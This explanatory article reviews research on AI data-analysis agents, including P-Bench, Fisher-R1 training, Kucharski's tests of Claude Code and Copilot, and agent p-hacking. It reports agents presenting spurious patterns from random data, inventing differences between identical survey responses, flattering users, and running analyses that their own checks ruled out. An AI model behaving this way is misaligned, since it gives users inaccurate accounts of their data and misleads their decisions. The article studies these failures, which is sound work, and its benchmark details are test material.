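Sometimes the extreme values are the interesting part. Some cancers have faulty DNA repair and accumulate far more mutations than others, and a researcher may want to know whether those tumours are purer. A rank test plays down how much higher their mutation counts are. The researcher would need to collect more of these tumours, because one or two provide little evidence, whichever test is used.

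Burden and purity can also be expected to be somewhat related for a technical reason. In a sample with few cancer cells, normal DNA dilutes the mutated DNA, so sequencing can miss mutations. The Spearman test may well be the better analysis of the P-Bench data, but its nonsignificant result is weak evidence that burden and purity are unrelated.

A rank test can also fail to measure what the user wants to know. One of the training tasks for Fisher-R1 compares the response times of two pools of servers, using 200 requests. The Mann–Whitney test, a rank test for two groups, gives p = 0.018, while Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives p = 0.07. Miao and colleagues treat the first result as correct and the second as a naive analysis that reaches the wrong conclusion. That is reasonable if the user wants to know whether a request to one pool tends to take longer. But an operator who pays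 for total computing time needs to compare the averages, and these data don't clearly show that they differ.

Other questions require adjusting for additional variables. One P-Bench task is to determine whether mutations in the gene PTEN are associated with metastatic disease among colorectal cancer patients, accounting for age and sex. The reference analysis is a logistic regression. A simple rank correlation between PTEN mutation and metastatic disease would not adjust for age or sex.

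Ranks also don't help when the observations depend on one another. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) studies pairs of series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. The two series are unrelated, but both drift, so they often happen to rise or fall together. If the observations within each series were independent, ρ would get closer to zero as the sample grew. Here its standard deviation stays at about 0.47 however long the series are. With 2,000 time points, any ρ beyond ±0.044 is significant under the standard test, so unrelated series will nearly always appear related. Switching from Pearson to Spearman only reduces the variance from 0.241 to 0.222. An agent that uses ranks whenever it is in doubt would therefore regularly report spurious insights about stock prices or website traffic.

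### What P-Bench measures

Each P-Bench task gives the agent a research question, a table of data and a description of the study. The task doesn't name a method, so the agent has to choose one, run it in the statistical language R, and report a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

The questions come from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials with public data. In one, the agent has to determine whether phone-based therapy reduced depression among older people living alone in India (the reference p-value is 0.876). An automated pipeline built the answer keys by running the reference analysis for each question and taking the p-value from the log rather than from the paper. Reviewers trained in statistics then audited every task.

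The tasks cover 17 families of methods, and no family accounts for more than 19% of them, so an agent can't do well by always running the same test. Miao and colleagues planted problems in some datasets and included data with outliers, unequal spread or repeated observations from the same cluster. They classed 203 tasks as easy and the other 222 as hard, because either the method needs careful specification or the data contain a planted problem.

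P-Bench has two scores. Raw is the share of runs with the correct decision. Strict also requires a p-value close to the reference, with both p-values first converted to a z-score:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so p = 0.05 becomes 1.96 and p = 0.5 becomes 0.67. A run passes Strict if its decision is correct and its z is within 0.5 of the reference z. In the PTEN task, the reference p-value is 0.0146 (z = 2.44), and any p between about 0.003 and 0.05 would pass.

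The conversion is sensible, because the difference between 0.1 and 0.0000000001 matters far more than the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. But the score can be harsh at both ends of the scale. In the therapy task, an agent that reported p = 0.5 would fail, even though 0.5 and 0.876 both indicate no real evidence of an effect. An agent that reported 10⁻¹² where the reference is 10⁻¹⁰ would also fail by the printed formula.

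Raw, on the other hand, is a lenient measure, because there are only two possible decisions and an agent that flipped a coin would score 50% on average. Miao and colleagues also don't report false positives and missed effects separately, so we can't work out an agent's false-positive rate from their results.

### Training on checked p-values

Fisher-R1 started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder is open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain it. Like a written skill, training is a form of guidance, but it changes the model rather than the prompt.

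The researchers generated 8,642 tasks with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote simulation scripts for 27 statistical methods. The researchers checked the scripts and varied the scenario, sample size, effect size, wording and random seed. Each script creates a dataset, runs the intended method on it and saves the p-value as the answer. Some datasets have no effect and some have a borderline one.

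In the first stage, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a sample of the tasks by a fixed workflow:

1. Look at the size of the table, the types of column and the role of each variable.
2. Examine distributions, missing values and correlations.
3. Check the assumptions of the candidate method.
4. Choose the method and run it.
5. State the conclusion.

Of the 4,611 solutions, the researchers kept the 3,851 that had a usable format and agreed with the answer key.

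The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. The model made eight attempts at each task, and each attempt got a reward:

reward = 0.9 × exp(−|difference in z|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0)

The reward calculation counted any z above 5 as 5. An attempt had to include reasoning, code and a readable answer to get any reward. Training then compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group of eight. In the server example, an attempt that ran the Mann–Whitney test would get the full reward of 1, while one that ran Welch's t-test would get about 0.52, because its z is off by 0.55 and its decision doesn't match.

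The reward doesn't directly check the method or whether the model examined the assumptions. Miao and colleagues left out these checks because several methods may be defensible, and they expected an unsuitable method to produce a p-value far from the reference. This saves the work of grading methods, but it also rewards the model for guessing which analysis the task's author intended.

The 7B model needed both training stages, imitation and reinforcement learning, to reach its best Strict scores. Imitation alone taught it to copy a careful workflow, including assumption checks, but did not make it more reliable in a single run. Its Strict score fell from 36.3% to 30.2% on easy tasks and hardly changed on hard ones (13.2% to 14.3%). Reinforcement learning alone raised the scores to 44.4% on easy tasks and 25.2% on hard ones, and the two stages together raised them to 65.7% and 30.6%.

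### The scores

The figures are averages over three runs of each task, in percent.

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| with StatQA fine-tuning | 70.1 | 38.6 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| with R documentation | 56.7 | 32.3 | 39.2 | 18.5 |
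| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| with StatQA fine-tuning | 75.4 | 38.9 | 55.3 | 27.3 |
| with R documentation | 84.1 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 29.1 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 93% of easy tasks, the best result in the study, but on 58% of hard tasks, not much better than a coin flip. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 50% on the hard tasks, probably in part because unreadable answers count as wrong.

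Fisher-R1-14B scored higher than GPT-5.4 on hard tasks, but by only 2.5 points on the Strict score. If we treat the 222 tasks as a sample of possible questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the lead could easily be due to the choice of tasks. The researchers report only how much the scores varied from run to run, which leaves out this uncertainty. The 7.5-point lead on Raw is more convincing, and the improvement over the untrained 14B model is larger still.

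Miao and colleagues also report how often at least one of three runs makes the right decision. On hard tasks, this happens in 81.1% of cases for Fisher-R1-14B and 68.0% for GPT-5.4. But three coin flips would include at least one right decision in 87.5% of cases, and a user with conflicting answers from three runs wouldn't know which to believe.

Comparing single runs of the 7B model on all 425 tasks before and after training shows more clearly what the training changed. The number of runs that passed Strict rose from 124 to 212. Operational failures, where the run broke down before the statistics could be right or wrong, fell from 185 to 36. Errors in choosing the method fell only from 50 to 29. So a good part of the improvement came from completing more analyses. This probably also explains some of the gain on Spearman tasks, where the untrained model solved 7 of 55 and Fisher-R1-7B solved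 42.

Training made Fisher-R1-7B much better at analysing clean data, but it still failed most tasks with a planted data problem, such as the few faulty rows in the tumour example. It passed Strict on 57.2% of clean tasks but only 23.1% of tasks with a planted problem. These percentages imply that it solved 21 of 91 such tasks, up from 11 before training. One likely reason for the low pass rate is that only 60 of the 8,642 training tasks contained planted missing values or outliers, and all 60 involved regression.

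Training the 14B model by reinforcement learning took about 36 hours on a single machine with Nvidia H200 processors. This is little compute by the standards of the field, but an ordinary spreadsheet user can't do it, and it only works for models whose weights the user can change.

### Lists of methods and pages of documentation

The table includes two weaker kinds of guidance. The first uses StatQA, a benchmark of 11,623 questions from *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024). A model is given the names, types and distributions of the columns, and has to pick the relevant columns and every method that applies, without running anything. GPT-4o got 44% right unaided, and 65% with a worked example and a written summary of when each method applies. A small open model, LLaMA-3 8B, reached 77% after fine-tuning on similar questions. In most of the remaining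 mistakes, the stronger models chose a method of the right general type, but the data didn't meet its conditions.

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on StatQA's training data. This raised Strict scores on the hard tasks by 8 points for the 7B model and about 4 for the 14B model. It made little difference on the easy tasks, where the 14B model got slightly worse. Someone who can name the right test still has to prepare the data, set up the model and read the correct number from the output, and StatQA's questions don't cover these steps.

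The second kind of guidance is documentation. *DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for 8,191 R functions. Each entry includes a profile of the data the function needs, such as the distribution it assumes, so the search can distinguish between methods with similar descriptions. The agent gets the documentation for the three best matches. In the developers' own test of 100 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of ten models from 31.8% to 62.2% and reduced the number of steps and the cost per task.

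On P-Bench, the same search system added about 5 points to each of the 14B model's scores. It added 5 points to the 7B model's score on hard tasks under Strict, but that model's scores on easy tasks fell by about as much as they varied between runs. Search probably helped less on P-Bench than on the DARE tasks because the agents already knew the methods they needed. The DARE tasks are based on example scripts for R packages, and many require a specialised function that a model may not know exists. P-Bench relies on linear regression and Spearman's test, which every model knows, including GPT-5.4, so documentation can't add much.

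Even in the DARE test, 378 of the 1,000 runs with documentation were wrong, and most of these reported an incorrect number, count or selection. On one task, all ten models received the right page and still reported results from the wrong model configuration.

### One question, one answer

Miao and colleagues acknowledge these limits of P-Bench. It tests one hypothesis at a time, always at the 5% level. The question states what to compare, so a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent corrects for multiple comparisons when it searches a whole table. The benchmark also doesn't check whether an agent can tell a tiny effect from an important one.

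Relying on a single reference answer is a more awkward limitation. In a task about seriously ill hospital patients, the dataset has 9,105 rows, but the reference analysis uses 5,732 of them after filtering and handling missing values. An agent that used a sound method to fill in missing values would analyse a different sample and could get a different p-value. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* notes that reasonable choices about variables, data preparation and methods can lead to meaningfully different conclusions.

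These differences can be large when the data contain outliers. For training tasks with planted outliers, Miao and colleagues give robust standard errors and trimming as examples of the standard treatment. Trimming the ninth tumour from the made-up data reduces the slope to zero. Robust standard errors leave the slope at 0.89 and change only its estimated uncertainty. One common version, HC1, relies on each point's distance from the line. Because the ninth tumour lies almost on the line, HC1 raises t from 4.2 to 11. Another version, HC3, corrects that distance for leverage and reduces t to 1.0. An agent that follows the advice "use robust standard errors" could therefore find much stronger evidence for the spurious slope or almost none, depending on the version it uses.

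The most useful answer to the tumour question would probably be that a regression finds an association, but a few tumours produce it and a rank test doesn't detect it. P-Bench can't reward this answer because the agent has to give one p-value and one decision.

### Newer models that notice and carry on

The most recent large models in the P-Bench study, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, date from spring 2026. Other researchers have since tested newer models for parts of the same weakness.

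The newer models are good at spotting bad data when someone asks them to. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted problems in public datasets, such as corrupted values or a category whose outcomes stand out, and asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify them. The models answered 83.8% of these questions correctly. P-Bench is harder in this respect because its questions are about tumours or depression, so the agent has to look for data problems unprompted.

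Agents seem to find it harder to act on a problem than to notice it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, industrial analyses in which some steps are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, if a measuring gauge is too imprecise, the agent should not go on to analyse the measurements. The check succeeds in some versions of the data and fails in others. The models went on to the next step 92% of the time when the data justified it, but refrained only 19% of the time when the data ruled it out. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported the result of the check and then ran the analysis that this result ruled out, much as GPT-5.4 did with the tumours.

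DMAIC-Bench's automatic score counts every unsuitable analysis as an error, although running one does less harm if the agent doesn't rely on it. Experts therefore also read a sample of the reports, without knowing which model had written them. They estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%).

Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The top-ranked agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have held back, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% without getting worse at its other decisions. Twelve of the 13 models stayed below 50%.

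The most recent evidence comes from *NIBench* (2026), which tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could judge claims about brain imaging as supported, contradicted or undetermined. On three questions, access to the data raised accuracy from 59.3% to 73.1% for Opus 5.5 and from 40.7% to 73.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On one of the three, however, Opus 5.5 was less accurate with the data (66.7%) than without them (75.0%). It was too certain in 18 judgements and too cautious in 11. In the two cases the study examines in detail, the agents obtained reproducible numbers but misjudged how much those numbers could support.

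## Claude Code: patterns reported in random data

An agent can choose a suitable test and still report noise if it runs many tests and presents the best result. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the mathematician Adam Kucharski describes an example. He simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, all random noise. He then gave the data to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns.

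Kucharski doesn't give the date of the test or the model version. Claude Code has run on several models since Anthropic introduced it in early 2025, so it is unclear which one produced these results.

### Twenty-five tests

The agent reported that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (ρ = −0.23, p = 0.019) and called this the strongest statistically significant finding. It added that people with no formal education reported nearly 2.5 times as many activities as those with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007). It also drew a chart and suggested that a slight upturn among postgraduates could reflect more flexible schedules.

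Kucharski asked whether it was sure the analysis was robust, as it had "compared a lot of things". The agent then counted about 25 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests is equivalent to multiplying the p-value by it:

25 × 0.019 = 0.475

The Benjamini-Hochberg method also gave 0.475, because it divides this product by the result's rank, and the agent ranked the education result first. The agent withdrew the finding and concluded that no result in the dataset remained significant after correction.

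A p-value of 0.019 is an ordinary result for a search of this size. If all the tests are independent and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one p-value below a given level is:

| Number of tests | Below 0.05 | Below 0.019 | Below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 72% | 38% | 0.25% |
| 55 | 94% | 65% | 0.55% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4.9% |

Claude Code chose a suitable test, unlike AgentAda without its library and GPT-5.4 on the tumours, and its only serious omission was not saying how many tests it had run. Its first answer did mention that it had covered "all pairwise correlations and group comparisons". A statistician would have taken that as a warning, but most users probably wouldn't.

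The count of 25 also looks too low. Eleven columns form 55 pairs, so if the agent tested them all, it ran more than twice as many tests as it counted. The education result fails with either count.

Some tests are hard to count. The agent set aside its comparison between people with no formal education and those with undergraduate degrees because it had picked the two most extreme groups after seeing the pattern. If education had five levels, an agent that looked at the five averages and tested only the widest gap would have run one test. But it would have chosen that test from ten possible pairs, so correcting for one test would not be enough. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) makes this point about agents in general. It found that agents' own corrections for multiple comparisons don't restore the promised error rate, because the set of tests they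 correct for also depends on the data.

The correction also makes real correlations harder to detect. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about ±0.20 to be significant at the 5% level in a single test, but about ±0.31 after a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would fall from about 86% to just under half.

It is also hard to tell how much of the agent's second answer came from statistical judgement, because Kucharski's question pointed to the problem and the agent may have given way to any expression of doubt. Asking the same question about data with a strong real effect would have helped to show whether the agent would withdraw a real finding too, but he doesn't report trying this.

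### The gap between women and men

Kucharski then opened a new session with the same data and again asked for interesting patterns. This time the agent reported that women averaged 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8, with p = 0.0001. It called this a "large, statistically robust gap" and suggested that women and men might spend their free time differently, or that women might count more activities as leisure.

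The correction that removed the education result would not have removed this one:

25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025

Running more than 25 tests could explain this result only if the agent ran at least 500, the number needed for the corrected p-value to reach 0.05. The second session did search more widely than the first, since it also looked at how the correlation between two behaviours changed across groups. Six behaviours form 15 pairs, and splitting each pair by each of the five demographic characteristics adds 75 analyses to the 55 simple ones. Even 130 tests would bring the corrected p-value only to 0.013.

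The agent may have miscalculated the p-value. The first session seems to contain a small error of this kind. The agent compared two education groups using Welch's t-test and reported t = 2.68 and p = 0.007. With at most 100 people, the p-value for that t is at least 0.0085. The normal distribution gives 0.007, so the agent may have used it instead of the t distribution, which has heavier tails. The same error would probably explain only part of the second session's result, because it would lower a p-value of about 0.0002 to 0.0001. A larger mistake is possible, but the reported figures contain no evidence of one.

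Chance is the third possible explanation. A p-value this small would appear in about 1 in 400 noise datasets with 25 tests each, or 1 in 180 with 55 tests. That is unlikely but not absurd, especially since people are more inclined to publish a demonstration when its result is striking. A mistake in the simulation could also have linked gender to leisure.

The two sessions are hard to reconcile. If the gap between women and men was in the data all along, a search of all group comparisons should have found it, and it would have been far stronger than the education result. But in the first session, Claude Code named education as the strongest finding and concluded that nothing survived correction. Either it skipped the comparison between women and men, which is plausible given how few tests it counted, or it got a p-value badly wrong in one of the sessions. Two different tests can also disagree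 about skewed data, but rarely by this much.

Anyone with the data file could check most of this in a few minutes by recomputing the gap, then shuffling the labels "woman" and "man" about 100,000 times to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large. Kucharski published the datasets for his test of Microsoft Copilot, but the post about Claude Code doesn't include the data or the agent's code.

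The agent gave no p-value for the second session's other two findings. The first was that the correlation between screen time and daily steps rose steadily with age, from −0.26 among people aged 18 to 30 to +0.17 among those over 70. If each of the four age groups had 25 people, the difference between those two correlations would have a p-value of about 0.15. Four random numbers also fall in rising or falling order one time in twelve. The second finding was that the same correlation was +0.44 among professionals and −0.31 among unemployed people. If each of the five occupation groups had 20 people, this difference would have a p-value of 0.02, but the agent had ten pairs of occupations to choose from, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.2.

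The agent drew practical advice from both, suggesting that public health messages stop treating screen time as uniformly bad and that efforts to reduce sedentary behaviour take occupation into account. The agent's explanations make the findings more persuasive without adding any evidence. It could probably have explained the opposite correlations too.

### Identical answers from different countries

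In the Copilot test, the reported differences did not exist even in the sample. In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski (2026) labelled 2,000 simulated survey responses "UK", labelled an identical copy "US", and shuffled the 4,000 rows together. When he asked Copilot how the two countries differed, it answered mainly in "tone, intensity, and wording style" and described the differences in detail.

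He then made five copies of a set of 200 statements about career aspirations and labelled the copies US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot's keyword count gave the same result for every country, but it then offered a more detailed analysis in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have helped, because sampling did not cause the problem. The ratios of 3 and 1.5 can't have come from a correct count of these responses, which would give a difference of exactly zero. Kucharski suspects that the ratios reflect the model's preconceptions about each country.

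In *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, Anderson Frailey (2026) tested that idea by rerunning both tasks on 22 May 2026 with the same responses but with the country names replaced by "Country 1", "Country 2" and so on. He expected Copilot to find no differences without nationalities to draw on, but it still described one country's language as vivid and metaphorical and the other's as more direct and intense. On the career data, it also gave each numbered country the flag of a real country: Canada, Brazil, Japan, Germany and South Africa.

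So stereotypes may have shaped what Copilot reported in the first test, but it reported differences even without country names. The wording of the questions may have contributed. Kucharski asked how the countries differ, which assumes that they do, and Frailey asked Copilot to look for differences.

Given the same files and questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Python scripts to count the statements, found that the responses were identical across countries, and suggested that the data might be a test. To make the task harder, Frailey had Claude write 1,000 different responses, assigned them to the countries at random, and asked for a new analysis. This time Claude reported "real but moderate" differences in opening verbs, certainty, sentence framing and themes.

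Those differences existed in the sample, as the gap between women and men may have, but they came from the random assignment. Suppose 30% of responses open with "I plan" and each of the five countries has 200 responses. The highest and lowest countries will typically differ by seven or eight percentage points by chance alone. Shuffling the country labels would have shown how easily gaps of this size arise. A later case examines checks that, like this one, alter the data.

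Other reruns gave mixed results. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* repeated the career test. Copilot's automatic mode and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 reported differences that didn't exist, while ChatGPT Instant and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code and found the duplicates. Copilot and Gemini also found them when switched to their thinking models. In Frailey's rerun, however, Copilot's "think deeper" setting still reported differences in the emotion data. The two tests used different tasks and labels, and nobody ran enough repetitions to show how much the setting matters.

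In an update to his post, Kucharski notes that other people tried the task with Claude. In one run, it reportedly identified the data as fake but miscounted the statements. It reportedly hallucinated in another run, after the user told it to act as a statistics expert. Kucharski also doubts that a counting script would help much with real surveys, where people express the same idea in different words. A common alternative is to have a model classify the responses one at a time, but its labels can be inconsistent or biased because it processes each response without the rest of the data.

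### Patterns in five random numbers

These are all single demonstrations, so they show that the error can happen but not how often. Later experiments measure false-positive rates for data-analysis agents directly. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of the problem on a larger scale by giving language models five numbers and asking them to explain the regularity in one sentence.

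The researchers prepared 724 series. Some followed a clear rule, such as adding the same number each time, and 100 consisted of random whole numbers from 1 to 99. An answer about a random series counted as correct if it either gave a rule that fitted the numbers or said the series was random. OpenAI's o3, one of the five models tested, judged the answers.

All five models scored 100% on rules based on adding a constant, but they were right only 27% of the time on average on the random series. The o3 and o4-mini models explained some series as atomic numbers, tarot or telephone country codes, although the numbers didn't fit.

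The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model it could respond that the series was random if it found no significant regularity. The table shows the share of correct answers for the random series.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that allows "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 31% | 30% |
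| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

Four of the five models improved greatly. With the sentence added, average scores on series with a real rule stayed the same or rose slightly. But those rules were exact, so the models were unlikely to dismiss them as random. Real effects in survey data are weaker and noisier, so the same permission could lead an agent to miss some of them.

The models had more trouble with series that followed a rule except for one number, which was off by one. Even with the new sentence, they averaged only 45% to 54% on these series. Those scores may overstate their accuracy, since "random" counted as correct here too, although "adds 1 each time, with one error" would be a better description. The models seem more likely to claim a rule when a series nearly follows one than when it is plainly disordered. This matters for data analysis, where chance often produces something that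 resembles a trend.

The o3 results also show that a model can reject a pattern it has just proposed. When o3 judged its own 100 answers about random series, it accepted only 52. Claude Code could also evaluate its own education finding, but it did so, and withdrew the finding, only after Kucharski raised the issue.

The experiment differs from data analysis in that the models received five numbers rather than a table, and the original prompt asked them to explain "the regularity", which implies that one exists. Five numbers also provide little evidence of randomness, and a polynomial can be fitted exactly to any five values. The researchers chose five because rules are easier to find for shorter series, but randomness is clearer in longer ones. The models date from around April 2025, so the percentages don't describe current models.

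### Trained to finish the task

Sara Altman and Simon Couch, who work on AI tools at the data science software company Posit, have proposed a reason for this behaviour. In the description of a talk about building data-analysis agents, they write that leading language models "are optimized to push tasks toward completion", rather than to slow down when something seems wrong. They argue that this works well in programming, where tests often show whether the code does its job, but not in data analysis, where it is less clear whether a result is correct.

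*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) describes the same difference. A data-analysis agent can revise its code and analytical choices, but it can't run a new experiment to test whether a pattern is real. The paper warns that such agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them.

The explanation fits much of what Kucharski and Frailey saw. Claude Code treated "are there any interesting patterns?" as a request to find some. When Kucharski asked about robustness, the task became checking, which it did well. Opus 4.6 rejected the premise of Frailey's question when a script could show that the responses were identical. It did worse when the right answer depended on recognising that a visible gap could be due to chance.

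The strongest experimental support comes from the number-series study, where the researchers changed only the prompt, by adding a sentence, and most of the models stopped inventing rules. Ishikawa and colleagues consider it plausible that the models are under an "implicit compulsion" to answer. Permission to stop also helped some of the agents in DMAIC-Bench, the test with industrial analyses. But both results show the effect of changing a prompt, and they don't show that training to complete tasks created the tendency. Testing that would require comparing models that differ only in this part of their training, which neither study did. Posit's evaluations don't test it either. One of them, bluffbench, measures how well models read charts that contradict their expectations.

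*Outrunning your headlights*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who works in bioinformatics, instead attributes the problem to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The writer has the impression that models favour tests likely to give welcome results, and interpret the results to suit the user. Kucharski also calls the agents "user-pleasing". Sycophancy could also explain why Claude Code withdrew its finding as soon as he expressed doubt.

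To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give an agent null data and tell it that the user hopes to find no differences. If sycophancy is the main cause, the agent should report fewer findings than it would to a user who hopes for some. If the main cause is a tendency to produce something to show for the work, the user's hopes should matter less than whether the prompt presents "no finding" as a complete answer.

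## Repeated analysis of one experiment

Claude Code reported noise after testing many pairs of columns. Specification search can also lead an agent to report noise when there is only one comparison to make. An experiment may test only whether a new page layout raises sales, but there are many sound ways to calculate the answer, and an agent can try ten of them in minutes.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, tested agents on experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Agents that revised their analysis after seeing each estimate reported an effect in 11.1% of the experiments, when 5% would be expected. The rate was 6.8% under the researchers' proposed rule, Lock Before Reveal, which lets an agent learn from results but not change the analysis of data it has already seen.

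### Ten rounds with nothing to find

The experiments used public databases of real activity, such as Amazon purchases, beer ratings and Formula 1 races. Each unit (a product, a user, a driver) has a history and a later outcome, such as how many ratings a user gave in the next 90 days. A random draw put each unit in the treatment or the control group with equal probability. No unit received a treatment, so these are null data.

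The agent had to choose how to use data from before the experiment to correct for chance differences between the groups. For example, the treatment group's average will be higher if it happens to contain more people who were already keen raters. In each of ten rounds, the agent proposed which features of the earlier data to use. Software then calculated the effect, the 95% confidence interval and the p-value on the full data and showed them to the agent. In the tenth round, the agent chose which analysis to report. It couldn't switch to another outcome or drop units, so it had much less freedom than Claude Code had with Kucharski's table.

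Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments, 60 random assignments on each of four tasks. Their false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%. With 240 experiments, a rate near 11% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so these figures are no evidence that any model avoided the problem better than the others.

### How valid tests add up to more than 5%

Each of the ten analyses is valid if the agent runs only that one. They give different answers because each corrects for different chance imbalances between the groups. Lu and Ding (2025), in *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking caused by strategically selecting covariates*, give an approximate formula, which for a single feature is:

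adjusted effect ≈ raw gap − (effect of the feature on the outcome) × (gap in the feature)

Suppose customers who saw a new layout spent €2.00 more on average than the others, with a standard error of €1.20 (p = 0.10). By chance, they had also placed an average of 0.2 fewer orders in the previous year, and each past order is associated with €2 of extra spending. The adjusted effect is 2.00 − 2 × (−0.2) = €2.40. Because past orders explain some of the variation in spending, the standard error falls to, say, €1.10, which gives p = 0.03. If the customers who saw the new layout had instead placed 0.2 more orders, the adjusted effect would have been €1.60, with p = 0.15. Adjusting is good practice in both cases, but an agent that sees both the raw and the adjusted result can keep whichever is significant.

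Lu and Ding prove that the smallest p-value over all possible sets of features falls below 5% too often unless the features don't predict the outcome at all. The features worth adjusting for do predict the outcome, so searching over them for the smallest p-value produces too many false positives.

The false-positive rate stays far below the 40% expected from ten independent tests, because the analyses share the same outcomes. For example, if an adjustment makes the confidence interval 10% narrower, the test statistics with and without it have a correlation of about 0.9. An agent that runs both analyses and reports the more significant result will have a false positive in about 7% of null experiments.

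The agent doesn't have to pick the smallest p-value for this to happen. In an example by Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent that sees a p-value of p for one analysis reports that analysis with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports something else. It would report a result with p = 0.04 nearly always and one with p = 0.9 rarely. Under the null hypothesis, it reports this analysis half the time, and the share of those reports with p below 0.05 is

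(0.05 − 0.05²/2) / 0.5 = 9.75%

This is almost twice the 5% that the test is supposed to allow, although the agent has only a mild preference for good-looking results.

### Why the first analysis is also above 5%

In the study by He and colleagues, the agent made its first proposal before seeing any outcome, so no search could have affected it. Its interval still excluded zero in 7.5% of experiments. The small size of the experiments may be part of the reason, because the formula for the interval is exact only for large samples and the Formula 1 task had just 45 drivers' records in each of ten batches.

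Chance probably explains most of the excess over 5%. The eleven models produced 2,640 results, but if they all analysed the same 240 random assignments, an unlucky assignment would count eleven times. In 240 independent experiments, a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% gives 18 or more false positives (7.5%) about 6% of the time, which is not very unusual.

A larger check supports this. He and colleagues drew 2,000 new assignments over ten tasks, this time with a known effect, and analysed them under Lock Before Reveal with features from two of the models. The intervals missed the true effect in 5.0% and 5.1% of cases. If the error rate were 7.5% on the four tasks in the zero-effect study and 5% on the other six, the expected overall rate would be 6%. That is near the limit of what is consistent with these results, so one of the smaller tasks could still have a problem.

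The fairest baseline for the search is therefore 7.5%, the false-positive rate of the agents' first analyses in the same experiments. Searching raised that rate by about half. He and colleagues write that searching doubles the false-positive rate, which is correct relative to the nominal 5%.

### Lock Before Reveal

The rule concerns only the order of events:

1. Divide the units into batches without looking at their outcomes.
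2. Before showing a batch to the agent, lock its analysis. The agent fixes the features, and the software fits its prediction models on earlier data only.
3. Reveal who was treated and what happened, score every unit with the locked analysis, and record the scores for good.
4. Let the agent use these outcomes to improve the analysis of the next batch, then return to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of all the recorded scores. To calculate a score, the software predicts the unit's outcome with treatment (m₁) and without it (m₀), then corrects the difference using the real outcome Y. If each unit had a 50% chance of treatment, the score is

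m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁) for a treated unit

m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀) for a control unit

Suppose a customer would spend €50 with or without the new layout, and a locked model predicts €44 in both cases. The customer's score is +12 in the treatment group and −12 in the control group, which average to the true effect of zero. A better model that predicts €49 gives scores of +2 and −2, which also average to zero but add less noise, so the agent can benefit from searching for a better model. The scores no longer cancel if the agent can choose the model after learning the customer's group and outcome. It could then predict €44 if the customer was treated and €56 if not, and the score would be +12 either way.

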